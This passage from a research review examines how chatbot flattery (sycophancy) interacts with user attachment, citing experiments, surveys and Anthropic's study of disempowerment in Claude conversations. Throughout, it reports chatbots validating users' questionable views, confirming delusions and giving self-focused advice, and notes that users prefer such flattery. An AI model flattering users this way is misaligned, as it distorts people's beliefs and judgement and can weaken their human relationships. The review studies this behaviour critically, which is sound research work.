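Flattery made people about equally sure they were right whether or not the chatbot's tone was friendly. Given the confidence interval, a friendly tone could plausibly weaken flattery's effect on conviction by about a quarter or strengthen it by nearly a fifth. A friendly tone is therefore unlikely to amplify the effect greatly, but it may do so modestly.

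The result for willingness to repair is less reassuring, because flattery reduced it slightly more when the tone was friendly. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval includes a reduction almost 50% larger with a friendly tone than without one. The Stanford team concludes that changing a chatbot's style is unlikely to solve the problem. Its data support that conclusion reasonably well for conviction, but less well for repair.

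A friendly tone is also a weak substitute for attachment, though it does seem to create some closeness. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt closer to a very warm AI than to a minimally warm one, by 0.76 points on the study's scale. But they also felt 0.41 points closer to a very competent AI than to a minimally competent one, so competence alone can make people feel closer to a chatbot. Participants in study 2a read a single message from a chatbot they had never used, so any closeness its "Hey there" produced was not the kind that makes people grieve when a company changes a companion app.

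#### Why the friendly flatterer gained no extra trust

A friendly tone did change flattery's effect on moral trust, meaning trust in the AI's integrity. The Science article reports an interaction of −0.57, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero. The preprint reports −0.63 for moral trust, and −0.57 with the same interval for the likelihood of using the AI again. One version probably contains a copying error, but the interaction for moral trust is negative in both.

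In the preprint, a friendly tone raised people's trust in the critic's integrity and slightly lowered their trust in the flatterer's, which left the two almost level. Compared with the neutral critic, trust on a scale from 0 to 7 was 0.61 points higher for the neutral flatterer, 0.41 points higher for the friendly critic, and 0.39 points higher for the friendly flatterer. The negative interaction therefore doesn't mean that people distrusted the friendly flatterer.

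The way GPT-4o rewrote the replies may be part of the explanation. In the pregnancy example, the friendly critic began by saying that it was important "to be honest with you, as a friend would", while the friendly flatterer made no such claim. People may also give a friend credit for telling them something unwelcome, since a friend who only wanted to be liked would have kept quiet.

The friendly flattering chatbot lost its advantage in moral trust but still changed people's view of the conflict as much as the neutral one did. People evidently don't need to find a chatbot especially honest to be swayed by its judgment. This counts against the idea that attachment makes flattery more effective by raising trust, at least where trust means belief in the chatbot's good character.

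### When the reply seems to come from a person

Study 2b provides stronger evidence that trust and influence do not always go together. Participants read AI-written replies in the neutral tone, but the researchers told half the participants that another person had written the reply.

People rated the supposed human 1.09 points higher than the AI on integrity and 0.56 points higher on competence, and they were more inclined to go back to it for advice. But the effect of flattery on their judgement of the conflict did not differ significantly between the two, so telling people that a reply comes from an AI may do little to protect them from flattery.

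If people responded to flattery mainly because they felt it came from somebody, the supposed human should have been more persuasive. But this human was a stranger, and people who believe a stranger's compliments no more than a machine's may still believe those of someone they have confided in for months. The study was also about the same size as 2a, so it could probably have missed an amplification of similar size.

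The researchers asked participants in study 2b how objective the adviser seemed and how close it seemed to the user. The question about closeness was the nearest the three experiments came to measuring attachment. In the article's main text, the researchers report that objectivity changed the effect of flattery, but they give no such result for closeness.

### Fairness may matter more than friendship

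In study 2b, the adviser's verdict made more difference to people who considered the adviser more objective. The interaction was 0.72 for conviction and −0.52 for willingness to repair, both significant. This suggests that a chatbot's flattery may persuade people more because the chatbot seems to have no reason to take sides than because it feels like a friend. People in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues also saw the flattering chatbot as unbiased. Similarly, the simulated user in the delusional-spiral model went wrong because it took each reply as impartial evidence.

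However, participants could only judge the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply. Someone who found the reply convincing would probably call the adviser objective, so being persuaded could have made the adviser seem objective rather than the other way around. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen participants that the adviser was impartial and the rest that it was partial, then show everyone the same reply.

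The lack of a neutral group also makes the interaction hard to interpret. People who consider the adviser objective might be no more affected by its flattery than others are, but more willing to accept that they were wrong when it criticises them. That would still widen the gap between the flattered and the criticised, and the regression would show an interaction. Perceived objectivity may therefore increase the effect of all kinds of advice, as closeness seemed to do for Drew's honest corrections in Sen and Lee's experiment.

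In study 2a, flattery had a stronger effect on people with a favourable attitude to AI. This difference was not significant in the live study, where people discussed their own conflicts, so a good opinion of AI in general may matter less when people have a personal stake.

People are also poor at noticing when a chatbot is biased. The researchers had instructed both chatbots to take a side, but in written comments after the live conversations, 7% of flattered participants and 8% of criticised ones described the chatbot as objective or unbiased. Participants commented freely, so many others may have thought about the chatbot's fairness without mentioning it.

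Someone can also be attached to a chatbot partly because it seems fair. A woman who has fallen out with her mother, for example, may prefer to discuss it with a companion app rather than her aunts because the app is not part of the family. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companionship, one participant trusted a companion's agreement and advice about her relationship with her mother, and was grateful for its support. Another went back to his companion several times about a girl he liked, and eventually asked whether he should just carry on living as he had been. Attachment could increase the effect of flattery by making the chatbot seem like the only fair judge available. These accounts cannot show that it does, because nobody checked whether the same people would have believed an unfamiliar chatbot as readily.

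### Agreement without the compliments

In the Stanford team's flattering replies, the chatbot told people that they had behaved well, whatever the tone. Sun and Wang separated adopting the user's opinion from complimenting the user, which usually come together in flattery. In their experiment on driverless cars, a chatbot that adopted the user's opinion scored 3.55 out of 7 for authenticity when it also complimented the user, and 4.09 when its tone was neutral.

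Participants' comments help explain the difference. Twenty-six people who talked to the chatbot that complimented and agreed with them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was "making good points", although the researchers had instructed it to side with him whatever he said.

Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in people's attitudes to driverless cars. In an exploratory analysis, they counted how many people with an initial opinion either kept it or held it more strongly afterwards:

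| Chatbot | Kept or strengthened their opinion | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the user's opinion, neutral tone | 72.9% | 0.40 |
| Adopted the user's opinion, with compliments | 67.9% | 0.34 |
| Stayed balanced, with compliments | 60.4% | 0.45 |
| Stayed balanced, neutral tone | 57.1% | 0.45 |

The table is weak evidence that agreement hardens opinions, and even weaker evidence that compliments change how much it does so. The chatbot that agreed without gushing appeared to reinforce opinions most, but in groups of this size, the gap between the top two rows is only two or three people. People whose opinions did not move also counted as reinforced, and the average change was larger with the balanced chatbots.

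The two tones may also have been too similar. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for how complimentary they were, and the neutral ones 4.81. The conversations lasted less than six minutes on average and were about driverless cars, which few people care about as much as a family conflict. The experiment does suggest that obvious flattery can make people suspicious. An attached user might be less suspicious of the same compliments after hearing them for months and coming to believe they were sincere, but the experiment couldn't test this because no participant had known their chatbot long enough.

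### Attachment in real conversations

Strong attachment is hard to produce in laboratory studies, but some of it is visible in chatbot companies' records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

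The researchers usually could not see what happened to users afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential harm. For distorted beliefs, the rating depended largely on flattery. Validating a questionable belief counted as moderate, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. Severe cases of this kind made up 0.076% of conversations.

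The model also rated four "amplifying factors", one of which was attachment:

| Rating | What counted as attachment |
|---|---|
| None | The user treats Claude as a means of getting tasks done |
| Mild | The user enjoys a comfortable routine with Claude, but their self-worth doesn't depend on it |
| Moderate | The user is strongly attached and puts Claude in the place of other relationships, for example by saying that it understands them better than anyone |
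| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with Claude, for example if they don't know who they are without it |

This definition is stricter than the questionnaires used in most experiments. In conversations that reached at least the moderate level, users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some had written files of anniversaries and shared history for Claude to read, so that the relationship could continue across conversations.

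Conversations with signs of attachment had more potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, such as a user saying that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, such evidence became more common with each step up in attachment. Attachment and treating Claude as an authority had stronger associations than the other two factors, general vulnerability and reliance.

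The first of these results mainly concerns how much flattery attached users receive, because the rating of potential was partly a rating of flattery. The second is closer to a test of whether the same flattery has more effect on them, since it compares only conversations in which Claude had already said something risky. But it does not hold the flattery constant, because "at least moderate" covers everything from validating a doubtful suspicion to confirming a delusion, and attached users may have had more of the worst cases.

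The study also cannot separate the effect of attachment from the effect of being the kind of person who becomes attached, or rule out that flattery caused the attachment. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not see whether attachment or flattery came first over weeks or months. They describe the four factors as correlates of harm, although the name "amplifying factors" suggests that the factors increase it.

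The way the researchers detected harm could even create part of the association, because they could count harm only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation. People who treat Claude as a partner or therapist are more likely to tell it how a confrontation with their sister went. Someone who used Claude once to draft an angry message and regretted it would usually have no reason to return and say so.

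The ratings are also less precise than the reported agreement suggests. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of the truth in every case except the severe ones. The same model also rated both attachment and harm from the same text, so an emotional conversation may have scored higher on both.

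Even so, the study is useful because it includes people with strong attachments discussing matters they care about, whom the experiments lack. Its results are consistent with the idea that attachment makes flattery more effective, but also with the idea that unhappy people are more likely both to become attached to chatbots and to believe them too readily. The strong association with authority is worth comparing with the result on objectivity. Users who deferred to Claude most often treated it as an expert, mentor or adviser, so believing that a chatbot knows best may be at least as risky as being emotionally attached to it.

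### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would need people who already have a bond with a chatbot, and would need to vary flattery among them. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gave people time to form a bond, but it assigned them to different levels of flattery, not of attachment. A better design could work as follows:

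1. Researchers recruit people who have confided in the same chatbot for several months. They measure attachment, loneliness and trust well before the test.
2. Each participant describes a real but minor conflict. The researchers choose at random whether the participant discusses it with their own chatbot or with an unfamiliar one, which has the same background information and the same tone.
3. The researchers also choose at random whether the replies are flattering, balanced or critical. They match the wording, so that the familiar and unfamiliar chatbots say the same things.
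4. Participants rate how right they were and whether they want to make amends. A few weeks later, the researchers ask whether they did.

If attachment strengthens the effect of flattery, the difference in effect between flattering and balanced replies should be larger when they come from the participant's own chatbot. The critical replies would show whether attachment strengthens the effect of everything the chatbot says. If it does, the sensible remedy would be to reduce the flattery and leave the attachment alone.

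Because participants would be randomly assigned to a chatbot, loneliness could not explain a difference between the groups. A familiar chatbot might still be more persuasive because it has given useful answers before, not because the user feels affection for it. The researchers could examine this by including people who have used a chatbot just as long for programming or office work and feel no attachment to it.

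In a second version, researchers could create the attachment instead of recruiting people who already have it. Kirk and colleagues found that people became somewhat more attached to a friendlier chatbot than to a colder one over a month. Researchers could repeat this and then give everyone the same flattering or balanced replies. They would also have to keep flattery equal during the month, because the steering that made the chatbot friendlier also made it more sycophantic on standard tests. The attachment would be weaker than that of someone who has used Replika for years, so a finding that it didn't amplify the effect of flattery would not rule out amplification in people with stronger bonds.

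Any such experiment would have to be large. Suppose it compared flattering with critical replies, as the live Stanford study did, and people's answers varied as much as they did there. A rough calculation suggests that it would need about 1,250 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that flattery had a 50% larger effect when it came from a familiar chatbot. If the effect were only 20% larger, it would need about 7,800. Comparing flattering with balanced replies would take even more people, because that difference is probably smaller. The experiment would need fewer people if each participant discussed several conflicts, some with each chatbot.

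The ethical problems are harder to solve. The Stanford team chose minor conflicts to limit distress, and told participants afterwards that the chatbot's verdict had been part of the experiment. An attached user might act on a companion's advice before hearing this, or feel betrayed to learn that researchers had been writing its replies. Researchers could give participants no more flattery than their own chatbots already do, with some receiving less, and offer everyone a balanced reply at the end.

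## What weeks of flattery and companionship do to users and their other relationships

Attachment may also increase harm by leading users to talk to the chatbot for longer, or to stop discussing problems with people who would disagree. Both changes take time, so researchers can't observe them in a single laboratory conversation. They have instead followed people for weeks or months, either in trials that assign participants a chatbot or in surveys of people who already use one.

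*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* provides the most direct evidence on flattery. Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the Oxford study of warm models, and colleagues at Oxford and Stanford ran five experiments with a total of 3,075 Americans between January and April 2026.

### The support people want from friends

Ibrahim's team first asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate how much they would want four kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Another 391 people discussed a problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot and rated the support they received.

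| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI | Flattering chatbot rated above neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | no significant difference | no significant difference |

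The figures are values of Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Flattery thus supplied the kinds of support people mostly want from friends and family, but it did not make people find the advice more informative.

In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally take their problem to, discussed it with one of the two chatbots, and then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (*d* = 0.26).

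The second result suggests how a user could hear less disagreement without becoming isolated. The man who quarrelled with his brother might see his friend as often as before but never bring up the quarrel, because he has already worked through it with the chatbot. A researcher who only counted the hours he spent with friends would miss this change. But the experiment only recorded what people expected and felt right after the conversation, so it doesn't show that they later avoided the subject with friends.

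### Three weeks of advice

In the longest of the five experiments, researchers randomly split 1,364 adults into four groups. The participants were chosen to match the American census on age, gender and ethnicity. People in three of the groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a chatbot that was flattering, neutral or challenging, depending on the group. The fourth group used no chatbot. The conversations covered personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan might be unwise, because uncritical support could do damage there.

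All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. GPT-4o tends to flatter even when it isn't told to, so the researchers added a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). The flattered participants were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70, *d* = 0.20). Both differences are small. A randomly chosen person from the flattering group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

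Flattery made no significant difference to how much time people spent with others (*d* = −0.03). This counts against the idea that a flattering chatbot quickly makes people withdraw, although three weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse. The finding on satisfaction is also somewhat tentative, because the researchers preregistered it as exploratory. Both findings come from comparing one chatbot with another, so they show what flattery adds to regular chatbot use, not the effect of regular use compared with no use.

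#### Little change in judgement

After their conversations, participants who used the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but no more certain than those who used the neutral one. The team also compared flattering and neutral chatbots in an experiment where 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. The flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

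These results bear on the *Science* experiments about quarrels, which found large differences between flattery and criticism. Criticism may have produced a good part of those differences by making people doubt themselves, though this is only a plausible reading because the two sets of experiments addressed somewhat different questions. The three-week trial also found no significant increase in how favourably people rated themselves against the average person, whereas Rathje and colleagues had found one immediately after a political conversation.

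Flattery could still lead people to act badly. Participants with the flattering chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. For example, someone unsure whether to end a friendship may end it on the chatbot's advice without becoming any surer that this is right.

### Why flattery seems to build the bond

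Feeling understood is one sign of attachment, and it grew over the three weeks of this trial, while participants' other reactions to the conversations did not. It started higher and grew faster with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one, where it grew a little. It grew even though the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

The researchers then estimated how much of flattery's effect on people's preference for advice passed through this feeling. Their method, mediation analysis, has two parts:

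1. Estimate how much flattery raises the feeling of being understood. Call this *a*.
2. Among people with the same kind of chatbot, estimate how much the preference for the AI rises with each extra point of feeling understood. Call this *b*.

The product *a* × *b* is the part of the effect that passes through feeling understood, and it was 0.22 of the total 0.37 points, or 59%. The same calculation gave 48% for finding the conversations helpful and 34% for being in a better mood. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Someone who feels understood will often also feel better. Greater certainty did not account for the effect.

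People seem to have turned to the flattering chatbot because they felt understood, which is closer to how people choose a confidant. Settling their doubts doesn't seem to have been the reason, because certainty didn't seem to matter. The researchers had assigned flattery at random and given all the chatbots the same instructions on tone, so the flattery must have strengthened users' feeling of being understood. This is the best evidence so far that flattery can produce at least part of an attachment, so attached users may be attached partly because a chatbot has flattered them.

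The second part of the calculation is weaker because nobody assigned participants to feel understood. Some may have liked the chatbot for another reason, such as boredom with their usual company, which then made them both feel more understood and prefer its advice. Feeling understood is also only one sign of attachment, and people can feel understood by a stranger without becoming attached.

The explanation for the fall in social satisfaction is less convincing. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, while the gap was only 0.13 points for those with the flattering chatbot. The narrower gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, and the researchers take this to mean that human company disappoints when a chatbot comes close to matching it. But the gap is calculated partly from how well people feel understood by others, which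 is also much of what makes social life satisfying. The gap and satisfaction would therefore probably be correlated even if nobody compared their friends with a chatbot.

#### What people choose

People may also seek out the flattery that makes them attached to a chatbot. In the last of the five experiments, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

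Its supporters were more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to feel understood and to call their choice the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to find the advice useful, and less likely to praise the chatbot's objectivity. Each conversation had only three exchanges, so the result describes first impressions, which matter commercially if an app lets new users pick a personality.

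### Whether some people reacted more strongly

The team had also planned to test whether flattery affects some people more than others. In the three-week trial, none of the main effects differed significantly by the strength of a person's social network, their agreeableness, or how much they trusted AI advice beforehand. In the experiment on confidants, closeness to the confidant made no significant difference either.

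Prior trust is the closest of these to attachment, so the result doesn't support the idea that a trusting relationship amplifies flattery's effect. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the more and less trusting halves. It had about 340 people in each group, and by a rough calculation it could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about 0.43 in *d*, more than twice flattery's overall effect. If flattery had no effect on one half and double the average effect on the other, the trial might well have missed the difference.

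No participant had a bond with their assigned chatbot when the trial began. The data support the researchers' conclusion that flattery can affect ordinary users, not just an isolated few, but the researchers leave open whether it affects users more when they are attached to the chatbot.

### Confiding in a companion

People who use companion apps have often formed a bond with a chatbot before a study begins. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* later published the study as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026).

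Only 11.8% of the users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Many people evidently find companionship in an app they started using for entertainment.

The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who mainly wanted companionship scored lower than other users. The coefficient for this difference was −0.48 when comparing people who used the app equally intensively, but −0.22 when comparing people with equally large social networks. Having more close friends and relatives was much more strongly linked to well-being, at 0.49 per standard deviation.

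The link between companionship and low well-being was also stronger among people who confided more in a chatbot (an interaction of −0.38), even though confiding in other people usually goes with better well-being. Zhang and Zhao suspect this is partly because a chatbot cannot share anything about itself in return (Stanford University, 2026).

The donated conversations suggest a simpler explanation, that distressed people have more to confide and would score low on well-being whatever they told a chatbot. Of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. The interaction also appeared only when the researchers used people's stated main reason for using the app. When they used people's descriptions of the relationship instead, it shrank to −0.11 and was not significant.

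Some publicity for the study went further than its data. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) has a causal headline, but a survey taken once cannot show that anything got worse. Stanford's other account has intense use going with poor well-being among people with small social networks. The published coefficients for intensity point the other way:

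link between intensity and well-being = 0.25 − 0.11·*N*

Here *N* is the size of a person's social network, in standard deviations from the average. More intense use went with higher well-being, and the link was stronger for people with fairly small networks (0.36 at *N* = −1) than for people with fairly large ones (0.14 at *N* = 1). The measure of intensity includes emotional connection to the chatbots, so it partly reflects how much people enjoy them. The lower well-being of companionship users did not depend on network size.

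#### The same app a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with them about a year later. People who used the app mainly for companionship at the first survey were using it more intensively at the second than others who had started at the same intensity. This fits the idea that a bond leads to more exposure. But people who had confided more at the first survey did not go on to use the app more, and companionship users were no more likely than others to have kept using it. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped.

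People who used the app more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). The team calls this displacement, meaning that chatbots take the place of human company. Even if that explanation is right, multiplying the two coefficients implies that someone whose use is one standard deviation above average would lose only about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being this way.

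The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the app led users to see less of their friends or users turned to it after their friends had moved away. Only 439 people answered that survey. At the start, they had been less happy and had used the app less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but dropouts may have differed in other ways.

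Another 12-month study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that changes in chatbot use had a small effect on later emotional isolation, and that isolation had a similarly small effect on later chatbot use. He warned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

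### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Unlike surveys, a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more emotionally engaging one, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished.

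The trial is best known for finding that people who used ChatGPT longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this part of the trial is no more conclusive about causes than a survey. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion report by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), found that people who already socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use also went with a drop in socialising during the month (−0.22), but that accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people, and an event such as a breakup might lead someone both to use ChatGPT more and to socialise less.

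The random assignment gives better evidence on whether a more sociable chatbot increases the time people spend with it. People assigned the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 11% more than the 5.56 minutes for those assigned the neutral voice. However, at average levels of use, both voice groups were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and the engaging-voice group was the least dependent. These differences faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer.

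Even these comparisons are not purely experimental, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people talked, which the type of chatbot had itself changed. If the engaging voice kept lonely people talking longer than the neutral one did, for example, the people who talked to each voice for ten minutes would no longer be similar groups, and the adjustment would undo some of the balance that random assignment created.

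Topic also had small effects, which conflict with Kirk and colleagues' findings. People assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent on ChatGPT than those who could discuss anything, whereas in Kirk's trial personal topics increased reliance. However, the comparison group in Kirk's trial had to debate government policy. People who choose their own topics can talk about whatever is troubling them that day, which may make them more attached than answering a prompt about their most treasured memory.

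Participants who trusted ChatGPT more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, and those who saw it as a friend were more dependent and socialised less. But the researchers asked about trust and friendship only at the end, so dependence may have come first. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes could simply reflect the time of year.

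#### A small group of heavy users

Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as users expressing affection or seeking support. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed any given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

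Most heavy users changed little over the three months the team followed them, though some became more emotional with ChatGPT and others less. If attachment does harm, it could fall mostly on a group so small that an average over all users would hide it. That may be why trials with ordinary volunteers find such small effects. Participants in the MIT trial used ChatGPT for barely longer than the five minutes they had agreed to, so few of them resembled the heavy users.

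### When companions relieve loneliness

Other experiments have found that talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A further group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human, and the analysis included only those in this group who believed it.

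| Activity for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger did. The researchers also say it worked better than YouTube, but that is less clear. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot and 3.1 with YouTube, and a rough calculation from the published results suggests that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in groups of 54 and 37 people. The difference between using the chatbot and doing nothing was much larger, but doing nothing meant sitting alone without a phone for 15 minutes, which is unusually dull.

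In another experiment by the same team, talking to a companion every day for a week reduced people's loneliness throughout. The team also compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a much simpler chatbot. Feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did. A similar feeling drew people to the flattering chatbot in the three-week trial, so feeling heard may both comfort people and attach them to a chatbot. But De Freitas and colleagues varied empathy rather than agreement, so their results do not show that a chatbot must flatter to relieve loneliness. In Ibrahim's trial, people came to feel somewhat better understood even by a chatbot that had been stripped of validation.

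The relief from loneliness may not build up over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a first-year student they had not met, chatted with Sam, a chatbot that listened, validated their feelings and checked in on them, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

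Students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, but talking to Sam did not reduce their loneliness any more than journaling did. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot does not let them give it. The students' behaviour fits this, since they were more likely to reciprocate with a person than with Sam, and those with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the habit after the study.

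### How the same chatbot can seem to help and to harm

Several of these findings seem contradictory only because the studies compare chatbot users with different groups. Suppose lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and using a companion chatbot lowers their score to 53, while sociable people score 30 and never use one. A survey would still find users 23 points lonelier than non-users. Character.AI users may be benefiting in this way, but the surveys of them could not detect it.

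A short experiment can lead to the opposite mistake. Loneliness pushes people to look for company, much as hunger pushes them to look for food. If a chatbot eases that loneliness one evening, the user may not ring a friend they would otherwise have rung. The experiment would record that they felt better that night but miss any weakening of the friendship over the following months. Folk told 404 Media that chatbots might be "social junk food" in this sense. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a two-year study led by Aalto University in Finland that points to a similar pattern, in which users are comforted at first but later drift away from human relationships. The study relies partly on social media data, so here too the effects of companions have to be separated from the reasons people started using them.

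Studies also differ in what they count as well-being. A chatbot could improve someone's mood after a conversation without making them less lonely after two weeks or more satisfied with their friends. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people enjoyed the friendly chatbots but showed no measurable gain in emotional or social health.

None of the studies of companionship and loneliness varied flattery separately from warmth, empathy or attention, so they cannot show whether users would be better off with a companion that was just as attentive but more willing to disagree. Of the trials here, only Ibrahim's isolated flattery, and its participants were ordinary adults, most of whom presumably had friends. For people without friends, it matters a great deal what they would be doing if they weren't talking to a chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, points out that students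 have many chances to meet people, and that companions might be more valuable to isolated groups such as elderly adults. For someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, the fairest comparison may be with the participants who spent 15 minutes doing nothing.

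## Which users are more vulnerable

Averages over ordinary adults can hide people on whom flattery has a much larger effect. Teenagers, lonely people and people with mental illness are the usual candidates. But people can be "vulnerable" to a flattering chatbot in three different ways:

- They may be more likely to become attached to it.
- The same flattering reply may influence them more.
- The same influence may do them more harm.

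Suppose a chatbot agrees with a fourteen-year-old that her parents will never understand her. She may be no easier to persuade than an adult, but she lives with her parents and depends on them, so she has more to lose if she stops talking to them.

Most research on which users are more vulnerable consists of surveys, so it mostly shows who becomes attached to chatbots. Researchers have to give different groups the same replies to learn who is easier to influence, and follow people afterwards to learn who suffers more. The flattery experiments compared a few kinds of people and found few significant differences, but they recruited ordinary adults and could easily have missed moderate differences.

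### Adolescents

In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation, and 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) similarly found that about 13% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 had asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those who had, 93% found the advice at least somewhat helpful.

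Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports more personal use. The organisation, which studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, though this question was broader than those in the other two surveys. A quarter of those who had discussed such things sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. They make up about 8% of all the children surveyed, which is probably the best indication in these surveys of how many are becoming attached.

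Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* gives a much higher figure, reporting that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. It counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions if teenagers used them to talk about their day or share feelings, so the figure does not mean that most teenagers have a bond with a chatbot.

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested which adolescents find a friendly chatbot appealing. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend and promised "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it was supportive but more matter-of-fact, and mentioned that AI has no feelings. Of the 253 who gave a usable preference, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the other, and the rest liked both equally.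 The adolescents also felt emotionally closer to the friend-like chatbot (3.6 compared with 2.8 out of 5) and trusted it slightly more (3.95 compared with 3.64).

Participants who preferred the friend-like chatbot were more stressed and anxious than those who preferred the other one, and their parents reported worse family relationships. The differences in anxiety and family relationships were each a little over half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for this kind of research. However, the friend-like chatbot also praised the student more, calling them "super brave", so some of its appeal may have come from flattery.

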